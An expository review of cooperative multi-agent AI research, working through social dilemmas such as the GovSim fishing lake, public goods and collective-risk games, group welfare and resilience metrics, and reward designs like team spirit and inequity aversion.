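# Cooperative AI agents that give up individual resource claims for the stability of the group

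## The conflict between an agent's own share and the group's resource

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents can improve their joint welfare, among themselves or with people, when their interests only partly align. An agent is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a self-driving car, a program that learned a game by trial and reward, or a language model that bargains for a customer. Such agents increasingly draw on limited resources such as computing time, a budget or road space. Part of the field therefore deals with agents that take less than they could, contribute to something everyone uses, or drop their own task so that the group or its resource survives.

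### What cooperative AI tries to improve

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's research programme and classifies situations by how far the agents' payoffs move together. In a game of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps the rest. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Mixed-motive settings fall between these, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI research had focused too much on pure conflict, and a rough keyword count supported this view. Around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with only 2% in economics papers.

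They also distinguish the standpoint of an individual agent from that of a social planner. The individual's problem is how to reach its own goals among other agents, by understanding them, communicating with them and making commitments they can believe. The planner's problem is how to raise some measure of welfare for the whole population, usually by changing the rules or institutions under which its members act. The same act can be right from one standpoint and wrong from the other, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

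The programme takes the agents' basic preferences as given. AI alignment deals with making a machine's goals match what its owner intends, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem because one party has priority over the other. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, among several parties whose preferences all count. This definition doesn't require anyone to lose, since joint welfare can rise with every agent better off. Later work has mostly studied cases where all agents can gain. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), for instance, tests language-model agents in scenarios where an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains that others share. An agent that permanently gives something up is a marginal case in the field as its founders defined it.

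### The social dilemma, worked out on a lake

Mixed motives are most harmful in a social dilemma, which Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, define as a situation in which every actor has an incentive to behave selfishly, yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the social optimum is the set of choices that maximizes the sum of all payoffs. In a social dilemma, this sum is larger at the optimum than at the equilibrium, but the optimum is unstable because each player could gain by deviating from it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, writes that gain as Δu, the player's payoff after deviating minus its payoff at the optimum, with everyone else's choices unchanged. When Δu is positive,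 the optimum will last only if something keeps the player from deviating.

Fisheries are the standard case of this conflict, because fish in open water are a common-pool resource. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Common-pool resources rank high on both. It is just as hard to keep people from using a public good, such as national defence, but one person's use takes little or nothing from anyone else.

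*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) describes a fishing lake in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If five agents each take 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and the agents can do the same every month. Fifty tons is the lake's maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace each month.

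If one agent takes 11 tons instead of 10, the group takes 51 and leaves 49, and the lake holds 98 at the start of the next month. To bring it back to 100, the agents must leave 50 tons in it, so they have only 48 to share, or 9.6 each. The agent that took 11 gains 1 ton and then loses 0.4, which leaves it 0.6 ahead if a ton next month is worth as much as a ton now. The other four lose 0.4 each, or 1.6 together, so the group as a whole loses 1 ton.

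If all five take 11 tons, they remove 55 and leave 45. The next month starts with 90, and the agents can take only 40, or 8 each, if they want to restore the stock. Each agent therefore gains 1 ton in the first month and loses 2 in the second.

| Choice in the first month | Agent taking 11, over two months | Agent taking 10, over two months | Group, over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | – | 20 | 100 |
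| One takes 11, four take 10 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 99 |
| All five take 11 | 19 | – | 95 |

The gain of 0.6 tons is the same whatever the others do. An agent whose four neighbours all take 11 ends with 18.4 tons if it takes 10 and 19 if it takes 11. Its extra ton reduces the group's catch next month by 2 tons, and it bears a fifth of that loss. If 10 and 11 are the only choices, the equilibrium is therefore for every agent to take 11, which gives a group total of 95 tons, below the optimum of 100 when every agent takes 10. The gain grows with the number of agents. A sole owner would bear the whole loss and have no reason to take the extra ton. With two owners, the taker would lose one ton next month and break even. With a hundred, it would keep 0.98 of its extra ton.

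All of this assumes that the agents restore the lake at once and share the cut in catch equally. If they instead ignore the missing fish and each keep taking 10 tons, one extra ton is enough to end the fishery, because the shortfall doubles every month. The lake opens with 98 tons, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and, in the seventh month, 36, which is less than the 50 tons the five agents want to take.

The field has inherited two expectations about how agents will treat a shared resource. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) describes a herdsman on an open pasture who collects nearly the whole gain from one more animal and bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin argues that appeals to conscience reward those who ignore them, and he calls instead for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed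 upon". Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, replied that whether users are trapped has to be found out case by case. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, and 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had worked out their own rules about who could fish where. Their positions are closer than their reputations suggest. Ostrom grants that people who do not know each other and cannot communicate behave much as the pessimistic models predict, and Hardin, in a later article for Econlib, limits his claim of inevitable ruin to commons that nobody manages. Still, someone who starts from Hardin expects a group of agents to exhaust a shared resource unless laws or prices stop them, while someone who starts from Ostrom expects agents that can talk, watch each other and punish to have a fair chance of keeping it.

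### Paying in: public goods and collective risk

The lake tests whether agents hold back. Two other games test whether they pay.

In a public goods game, each player starts with some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all players, regardless of who contributed. With n players and a multiplier of r, a player who contributes one unit gets back r/n units. When r is greater than 1 but smaller than n, each contribution increases the group's total but leaves the giver with less, which is the social dilemma again. With five players and a multiplier of 2, a player who gives one unit gets back 0.4 and is 0.6 worse off, while the other four gain 1.6 between them. The lake example has the same numbers under the assumption of prompt repair, with each ton of fish left in the water counting as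 a contribution of one ton to a public goods game with a multiplier of 2.

A player who benefits from the shared pool without contributing is free-riding. In the ordinary public goods game, a player always does better by free-riding, and the benefit from the pool rises linearly with total contributions. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* contrasts this with a game about preventing a loss, in which the outcome depends only on whether the group's contributions reach a threshold.

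That game is the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced as a model of climate policy in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gives the original figures. Six people received 40 euros each and could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability that the experimenters set at 10, 50 or 90%. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it.

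*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the same game and works out what a player should do. Call a player's total contribution x and the probability of disaster p. If the group reaches 120, the player keeps 40 − x. If it misses, the player can expect (1 − p)(40 − x). When the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. When nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at p = ½, so the group does best to contribute nothing when p is lower and exactly 120 when p is higher. At p = 0.9, each player keeps 20 units if they split the target, but can expect only 4 if nobody contributes.

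The incentives in this game differ from those of the lake. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk short of certainty, since no single player can raise 120 units out of 40. But above p = ½ there are also equilibria in which the group reaches its target. If contributions total exactly 120, a player who withdraws makes the group miss the target and can then expect only 40(1 − p). It does better to stay in as long as its own contribution is no more than 40p, which is 36 units at p = 0.9. So at high risk, a purely selfish player who trusts the others to contribute will contribute too. *Institutional AI* says that in mixed-motive games the equilibrium and the optimum systematically diverge. That is too strong for this game, because at high risk the optimum is itself an equilibrium, and the group's difficulty is reaching it. Some conflict remains, since each player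 would still prefer others to do the contributing. Huynh and colleagues also show that in any group that reaches the target, a player who contributed 2 units less than its neighbour finishes 2 units ahead.

### Restraint and sacrifice

In all of these games an agent can be said to give something up, but it matters a great deal whether the agent gets it back.

Suppose instead that, after one agent takes its eleventh ton from the lake, nobody restores the stock, and the five agents take half of what they find each month, in equal shares. The lake stays at 98 tons and each agent catches 9.8, so the agent that took the extra ton now catches 0.2 tons less every month. After five months it has lost the ton it gained, and from then on it is worse off than if it had stayed at 10. An agent that can foresee this will stay at 10 for its own sake. Piatti and colleagues point out that in their simulation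 even a purely selfish agent, if it cares about its long-term catch, has to weigh what it takes now against what it will be able to take later.

This restraint is prudence, like that of a farmer who keeps back seed corn. The agent takes less than it could now so that it can catch more fish later. It would do the same if it were indifferent to the other four agents, so a healthy lake is weak evidence that the agents fishing it give any weight to each other's interests.

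When the group repairs the lake promptly, an agent that limits its catch to 10 tons gives up 0.6 tons that it never recovers, and the other four agents gain 1.6 tons between them. This is a sacrifice, meaning a loss that an agent bears for others and does not recover. The plainest example is a contribution to a one-round public goods game. The agent catches 10 tons in both versions of the lake, so an observer who saw only the catch could not tell whether holding back was a sacrifice. The observer would also need to know how the others would have responded to an eleventh ton and how many months remained. If they would have responded by overfishing too, for example, holding back may have been prudent.

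A sacrifice also has to benefit someone. Huynh and colleagues ran the collective-risk dilemma with the probability of disaster set to zero, so contributions could not protect anyone. Four of the five models they tested contributed anyway. Players can also keep contributing after the fund has reached its target, when more contributions no longer help. Such contributions look generous in a table of averages, but they reduce the giver's share without helping anyone else. A model that makes them may be contributing its fair share out of habit rather than weighing the group's need against its own.

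How much an agent gives up depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a designer trains an agent to value every other agent's ton as highly as its own. Judged by its own preferences, that agent loses nothing by staying at 10 tons, because it cares about the group's total and taking 11 would reduce that total by a ton. If preferences are given, as Dafoe and colleagues assume, such an agent arguably never sacrifices anything, but that seems to rule out the report's subject by definition. It is more useful to measure the loss in tons, money or finished work, before adding any weight the agent places on others, and to treat that weight as one possible explanation of why the agent accepts the loss.

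The most an agent can give up is its own task or its continued operation. Imagine several agents running jobs on a computer that has too little memory for all of them, where one agent ends its job so that the rest can finish. If it runs the job overnight instead, it only gets its result a little late. If it abandons the job, or accepts a shutdown from which nobody will restart it, it loses far more than a fisher who gives up 0.6 tons. The fisher is still there next month, and a grateful neighbour might return the favour. An agent that never runs again can't benefit from any later favour, so accepting the shutdown can't serve its long-term self-interest, however patient it is. Machine agents also often act on behalf of particular people, so when one drops its task for the good of the group, the person waiting for the result may lose out too, perhaps without having agreed to it.

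## Measuring the group's welfare and the survival of its resource

To judge whether restraint helped a group, researchers have to measure how well its members fared and what happened to the resource they share. Total reward is an adequate measure for a single agent learning alone. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue that no single number is adequate for a group with mixed motives. They propose four measures, which Piatti and colleagues later adapted for GovSim.

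### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Perolat and colleagues' agents walk around a map and collect apples for 1,000 steps. Apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and none grow back in a patch that the agents have picked bare. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

Let n be the number of agents, T the number of steps and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

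U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / T

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics. It compares every agent's reward with every other agent's:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)

E is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and 1/n when one of the n agents collects everything. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.5 in a group of two but 0.2 in a group of five, so comparing scores between groups of different sizes is risky.

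Sustainability is the average time at which the agents collect their rewards:

S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collected something. A group that picks at a steady rate throughout the game scores about 500, and one that strips the map evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100. The score depends on when agents collect apples, not how many, so a group that found a handful near the end would outscore one that harvested well from start to finish.

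Peace is the average number of agents in play at any moment. If F is the total number of steps that agents spend in time-out, then:

P = (nT − F) / T

With twelve agents and no hits, the peace measure P is 12, and each full time-out lowers it by 0.025. Measuring peace is useful because a resource can survive even when no agent holds back. In Perolat and colleagues' training runs, peace declined while efficiency and sustainability recovered, because agents in time-out pick no apples.

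### What a sum of payoffs leaves out

Efficiency and equality can rank the same groups in opposite orders, as with groups A and B below. Each of these two groups has four agents that harvest for ten steps. Group C has the same total as B.

| Group | Each agent's harvest | Efficiency | Equality | Product of harvests | Smallest harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
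| B | 30, 12, 9, 9 | 6 | 0.725 | 29,160 | 9 |
| C | 48, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.45 | 3,072 | 4 |

In group B, the differences within the six pairs of agents are 18, 21, 21, 3, 3 and 0, which sum to 66. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 132 / (2 × 4 × 60) = 0.275 and equality is 0.725. Group B is more efficient than group A but less equal.

B and C have the same efficiency, although three of the four agents in C get less than half of what they would have had in A. A designer who cared only about the sum would have no reason to prefer B to C.

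The Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them, so an extra unit raises the product most when it goes to the agent with the least. This measure ranks B first, then A, then C. Judging each group by its worst-off member gives the order A, B, C. Choosing between the two measures is a moral decision rather than a technical one, because it depends on whether gains of 20 and 2 for two agents in B make up for a loss of 1 each for the other two.

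The choice of welfare measure matters a lot when an agent gives up everything. Suppose one agent in group A abandons its whole harvest, and each of the others goes from 10 to 15 as a result. The total rises from 40 to 45, so efficiency improves. The Nash product and the worst-off payoff both drop to zero, and would do so however much the other three gained. Under either of these two measures, such a sacrifice can therefore never improve on an outcome where everybody has something. Judged by the total, it is an improvement whenever the others gain more than the giver loses, even if the same agent always gives.

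Adding up agents' payoffs also requires a common unit. Fish catches already have one, but adding one agent's finished reports to another's completed deliveries requires an exchange rate, and the choice of rate can change which group ranks higher. The Nash product avoids this problem because it multiplies the payoffs. If we count one agent's payoff in half-tons instead of tons, every group's product doubles and the ranking stays the same.

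Equality is just as misleading by itself. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes an agent that learned to distribute a common pool among human players. In that study, inequality was lowest after welfare had collapsed, because nobody got anything. In Piatti and colleagues' results, two models scored about 91% for equality even though all their runs ended in the first month.

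### Survival and over-use

Piatti and colleagues measure the state of the resource more directly. In GovSim, the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above that level, up to 12, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. An agent's gain is its total catch.

For over-use they first define a sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If h(t) is the stock in month t and g is the factor by which the remaining fish multiply, the threshold is:

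f(t) = the largest x for which g × (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)

Since fish in GovSim double, the threshold is always half of the current stock. Over-use is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the threshold. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with a limit for the whole group, so five agents could empty the lake by taking 20 tons each, and over-use would be zero. At most one of the five agents can take more than half the lake, so over-use in a game that lasts a single month could not exceed 20% under this formula. One model averaged almost 39% in such games, so the published figures must use some other comparison.

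A group can do well on survival and over-use and still waste most of the resource. If the agents take 90 of the lake's 100 tons of fish in the first month, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20, and the group can then take 10 tons a month, which the lake replaces. The fishery survives all 12 months, and the agents overfish only once. But they catch a total of 200 tons, when they could have caught 600 by taking 50 every month. GovSim's efficiency measure reflects this loss because it divides the total catch by 12 × f(0), or 600 tons, and caps the result at 100%. This group scores 33%, compared with 17% for a group that empties the full lake at once.

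Some researchers combine the measures into one score. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives survival time, survival rate and over-use a weight of 2/8 each, and gain and equality 1/8 each, on the grounds that the first three bear directly on sustainability. Because survival time and survival rate overlap heavily, half of the score depends on survival and only an eighth on how much the agents caught, so the group that fished its ruined lake for 11 months would score very well.

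### The largest harvest that lasts

In place of GovSim's monthly doubling, models of real fisheries often use a logistic curve, on which growth slows gradually as the stock approaches what the lake can hold. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, language-model agents share an energy reserve that refills along such a curve. With a stock of S, a capacity of K and a growth rate of r, the regrowth per round is:

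G = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Regrowth is zero when the lake is empty, because there is nothing to breed, and when it is full, because there is no room. Its slope, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero at S = K/2, where regrowth peaks at rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield.

In a lake with K = 100 tons and r = 1, a stock of 50 tons grows by 25 tons a month, and a stock of either 25 or 75 tons grows by 18.75. A fall from 100 tons to 50 is therefore not a sign of overfishing, since the lake is most productive when it is half full. A group can harvest 18.75 tons a month from a stock of either 25 or 75 tons, but the larger stock can withstand a much worse season.

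Harvesting exactly the maximum leaves no room for a loss of stock. Suppose a group takes 25 tons a month from a stock of 50, and disease cuts the stock to 40. Regrowth is now 24, so the stock falls to 39, then to 37.8, and keeps falling faster until the fish are gone. To survive such a loss, the agents have to take less than the maximum in good times or cut their catch when the stock drops.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the half-full mark, K/2, to define a reserve gap. For each round they take the percentage by which the reserve is below that mark, counting zero if it is at or above it, and then average over all rounds. Heavy use also damages the reserve, which reduces its capacity K and so lowers the mark. They therefore report lost capacity next to the gap, because otherwise the damage would make the remaining stock look healthier.

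### When depletion was avoidable

A resource can run out even when nobody does anything wrong. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a version of GovSim in which five agents need 7 tons each per month, 35 in all, while the lake's capacity shrinks until it can replace only 28. Even careful fishing cannot meet all five agents' needs indefinitely.

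Depletion can be the best choice for the group. If everyone knows that the game ends after month 12, and only fish caught by then count, the group does best to take 50 tons a month for eleven months and all the fish in the last. The best choice also depends on patience. A sole owner who leaves a ton in GovSim's lake has two tons next month, so leaving it is better only if a ton next month is worth more than half a ton now.

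To tell such cases from real failures, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare what the agents did with two calculated outcomes. Both calculations use the same reserve, possible actions and discount factor γ, where a payoff t rounds ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

- In the social-planner benchmark, one decision maker chooses a policy for all agents to maximise the sum of their discounted payoffs. The idea goes back to economists' analysis of a fishery with a single owner.
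- In the open-access benchmark, each agent chooses its own policy to maximise its own discounted payoff, given what the others do. It ignores the harm it does to them.

If the planner keeps the reserve going, depletion was avoidable. If the open-access agents drain it under the same conditions, the conflict between individual and group interests is enough to explain the loss, and a rule or a price might prevent it. More surprisingly, the real agents may drain a reserve that both calculations preserve. Selfishness doesn't explain that, because a selfish agent with enough foresight would have held back. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report this pattern for the language models they tested.

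Whether open-access agents preserve the reserve depends on the discount factor γ. When their combined demand is 20% above the reserve's maximum sustainable yield, they preserve it at γ = 0.95 but leave an average gap of 58% at γ = 0.90. A payoff 20 rounds ahead keeps 36% of its value at γ = 0.95 but only 12% at γ = 0.90. The researcher chooses γ and does not give it to the language models, so the claim that they were shortsighted "even by selfish standards" depends partly on whether that γ is reasonable.

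For the planner's result, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues search only among policies in which every agent contributes, saves and requests constant fractions of energy. They find one that preserves the reserve, which proves that preserving it was possible. If they had found none, a policy that adjusts to the state of the reserve might still have preserved it. The open-access result is an approximate equilibrium, and other equilibria may exist.

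### Resisting shocks and recovering from them

A group may manage a resource well for a year and lose it in the first bad month. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Robustness is the reward a group can expect during a disturbance. Resilience is the reward it can expect after the disturbance stops, starting from the disturbed state. In more than 82,000 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance, neither property carried over reliably from one kind to another. Agents that coped well with errors in everyone's actions could still fail when one agent received false observations. All agents in these experiments share one reward, so they have no conflict of interest, but the result is a good reason to specify which disturbances a group can withstand when calling it stable.

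Another approach measures how large a shock the group can absorb. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulates communities of language-model agents that can settle at a high population or collapse, and estimates the range of conditions from which they return to the high population. When this range is smaller, a smaller shock can make the community collapse. A community can weaken in this way without a drop in output. Strengthening one of the agents' values lowered a community's cooperation score from 0.9 to 0.7 while its productivity rose.

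Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, combine resistance and recovery in one score. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. To measure it, they track an indicator such as the number of apples left, once with a shock and once without. For a single shock, the score is:

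J = (a + F × b + G × c) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the time before the shock, b the time from the shock to the lowest point, and c the time from there to the end of the recovery. F is the indicator's total during the fall, divided by its total over the same steps without the shock, and G is the same ratio for the recovery. Suppose a shock comes at step 100, the lowest point at 150 and the end of the recovery at 250, and the group keeps 60% of its normal apples during the fall and 80% during the recovery. Then J = (100 + 30 + 80) / 250 = 0.84. The score also depends on when the shock comes, because the time before it counts in full. If the same fall and recovery had begun at step 200, J would have been 0.89.

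A group's condition is usually measured with several indicators. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) combines them with a harmonic mean, so that good scores can't easily make up for a very bad one. If three indicators score 1 and the fourth scores 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.57.

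### People and language models under the same shocks

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, used this kind of score to compare groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents. Both played an apple-harvesting game with six trees and at most 64 apples. Apples grew back as long as some were left on the tree, but a tree disappeared for good when someone picked its last apple. A bot harvested without restraint throughout the game.

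One, two or three times per game, the experimenters suddenly removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70%, sparing trees that had only one apple left. This gave nine scenarios, which every group played in the same order, from mildest to harshest. Only some groups could communicate. People sent ten-second voice messages, and the GPT-4 agents wrote up to 50 words at a time. After each scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and kept the lessons in memory. The score combined the number of apples, the number of trees, the equality of consumption and how long players waited between apples.

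The human groups were more resilient than the GPT-4 groups. Their scores stayed high as the losses grew, and communication helped them only a little. GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate did much worse with each increase in difficulty. Communication improved the GPT-4 groups' scores at every level, but they still did badly when losses were both frequent and large. People and agents ate at similar rates, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the groups differed in resilience because agents tended to take the last apple on a tree, while people tended to leave it.

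A second experiment ran for 1,000 steps, four times as long as the first, with slower regrowth. Only people took part, because the GPT-4 groups had routinely used up everything before step 250. The human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. On average, the orchard held about a quarter of its possible apples and 60% of its trees, so the people kept the resource alive but much reduced.

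The comparison probably overstates how much of the gap is due to shocks. The groups behaved differently even in undisturbed games, but Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measured all of them against one baseline, taken from the median of the four conditions. This was sensible, because a shock would change little for a group that always strips its trees, so the group would look resilient against its own baseline. But with a common baseline, such a group gets a low score whether or not a shock occurs. The fixed order of scenarios also gave people practice before the hardest ones, which may partly explain why their scores held up. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The researchers suspect that other language-model agents with memory and planning share its weaknesses, but they tested only this one.

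Equality was slightly lower in the groups that could communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the players were keeping the bot away from the apples. If so, the equality index included the bot as a member of the group, and equality fell because the other players were protecting the trees.

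## Training agents to count other agents' rewards

A designer can change how an agent treats a shared resource by changing its reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. When several agents learn in the same world, each one's actions also alter the rewards the others learn from, so the group can do worse even as every member gets more skilful.

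Researchers tried the main reward designs between 2017 and 2020 on small neural networks trained from scratch. Those networks are primitive by today's standards, but the same incentives apply to any agent that learns from reward.

### What selfish learners did

Perolat and colleagues rewarded each agent in their apple game only for the apples it picked itself. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the task was not too hard for the networks.

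Training in the group went through three phases. For about 900 games the agents moved more or less at random, and apples stayed plentiful. They soon stopped using the time-out beam because it brought them nothing. Then they became good at heading for the densest patches, and the orchard began to collapse in every game. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about halfway through each game, and the agents collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

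The total harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games, as the agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam when apples were scarce left more for themselves. They gradually started doing this when apples were plentiful too, and the harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often stripped the orchard before the game ended. This suggests that the apples had lasted mainly because fewer agents were picking, rather than because the agents had learned to pick less.

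In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and, like a sole owner of the lake, harvested sustainably inside it. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map and earned less.

This solution can distribute rewards very unequally. On maps with walled regions, a region with a single entrance was easy to guard, and the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. By the end of training, the fighting was itself a social dilemma. An agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average reward was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it.

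### How much concern the lake requires

If agents cared about each other's harvests, they might hold back without anyone forcing them out. The lake example shows how much they would have to care. When the group repairs the stock promptly, an agent that takes an eleventh ton finishes 0.6 tons ahead over two months, and the other four lose 1.6 tons between them. Suppose the designer rewards each agent with its own catch plus w times the sum of the others' catches:

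R′ᵢ = Rᵢ + w × (sum of Rⱼ over all other agents j)

The eleventh ton now changes the agent's reward by 0.6 − 1.6w. The agent breaks even at w = 0.375. Above that, it does better by staying at 10 tons, even if it values a neighbour's fish less than its own.

Another common design mixes the agent's own reward with the team average R̄, using a team weight τ between 0 and 1:

R′ᵢ = (1 − τ)Rᵢ + τR̄

The eleventh ton reduces the group's total catch by 1 ton, or 0.2 tons per agent, so the agent's reward changes by 0.6(1 − τ) − 0.2τ. It breaks even at τ = 0.75. The degree of concern is the same as before, even though the value is twice as large, because the agent's own catch is also part of the average. At τ = 0.75, a ton of its own counts for 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 and a neighbour's ton for 0.15, which is 0.375 times as much.

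For a group of n agents, the thresholds are w = (n − 2) / (2(n − 1)) and τ = (n − 2) / (n − 1).

| Agents on the lake | Weight w on the others' summed catch | Team weight τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.990 |

In a large group, the taker gains nearly 1 ton and the others lose nearly 2 tons, so w approaches one half, while the team weight approaches 1.

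The limit of one half comes from the fish doubling each month. If the remaining fish multiplied by g each month, w would have to reach (n − g) / (g(n − 1)), which approaches 1/g in a large group. If the stock grew by only a quarter each month, that limit would be 0.8. Catching an extra ton does the others less harm when the stock grows slowly, so each ton they lose has to count for more.

The incentive changes direction at these thresholds, but a learner also has to detect the change. At w = 0.4, taking the eleventh ton lowers the agent's reward by only 0.04, which is easy to miss when the other agents' behaviour keeps changing. An agent trained with w = 0.4 also still gives up the same 0.6 tons.

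### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI used the team-average mix in OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the team weight τ "team spirit". Some rewards, such as those for winning or destroying a tower, went to every hero on a team. Others, such as those for collecting gold or staying alive, went first to the hero that earned them, and team spirit determined how much of them was shared with teammates.

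The designers wanted τ = 1 in the end, since only the team's success mattered to them. But they started training at 0.3 and raised the weight later, because early sharing made it hard for a hero to tell which of its actions had worked. If five heroes' rewards vary independently and a good move raises only the mover's reward, averaging divides the effect of the move by 5 but the random variation by only √5, or about 2.2. A hero would then need about five times as many games to detect that the move was good. This credit assignment problem gets worse as the team grows.

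In the main run, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0. In a later rerun, the designers began raising it to 0.8 on the thirteenth day, and the system matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1.0. The rerun changed other settings too, so it does not isolate the effect of team spirit, but it shows that the system could reach this skill without full sharing. On the five-agent lake, a team weight of 0.8 would be just enough to stop agents from overfishing, and 0.3 would be too low.

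OpenAI Five provides evidence about learning, but little about whether group reward taught agents to sacrifice their own score. The five heroes won or lost together, and the designers rewarded gold only because it usually helps a team win.

Full sharing can also produce "lazy agents", which contribute little and benefit from their teammates' work. These agents have probably not learned which of their actions help. Free-riding would not explain their idling, because an agent that receives an equal share of the team's reward gets less if it idles when its work would have raised the total. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, raise further objections to rewarding agents only for the group's total. An agent may get credit for things it had nothing to do with, and it may learn to rely on the particular partners it trained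 with. A designer also may not have access to every agent's rewards, for example because they are private.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues took their alternative from behavioural economics. In the inequity aversion model of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, an agent loses some utility when others have more than it does, and some when it has more than they do:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0)

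Both sums run over the other agents. The weight α applies when an agent has less reward than another, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β applies when it has more, which they compare to guilt.

On the lake, an agent that takes 11 tons while the other four take 10 finishes 1 ton ahead of each of them. It gains 0.6 tons and loses β, the guilt weight, so a β of 0.6 is enough to stop it. If one of the other four also takes 11, the agent is ahead of only three neighbours, and β has to reach 0.8. With two others overfishing, the threshold is 1.2. If all four overfish, no amount of guilt helps, because an agent that joins them is ahead of nobody. Envy by itself makes matters worse, since an agent that stays at 10 tons among overfishers also loses reward for being behind them. Envy can help only if the agent has some way to make the others take less.

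Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games, Harvest and Cleanup, where picking an apple earned 1 point. Harvest worked much like the apple game of Perolat and colleagues. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

The designers also had to compare rewards that arrived at different times. They gave each agent a running total of its recent rewards, in which older apples gradually counted for less, and based the guilt and envy penalties on the differences between these totals. A single apple could therefore affect the penalty for many steps, so their best settings, α = 5 and β = 0.05, can't be compared with the weights for the lake.

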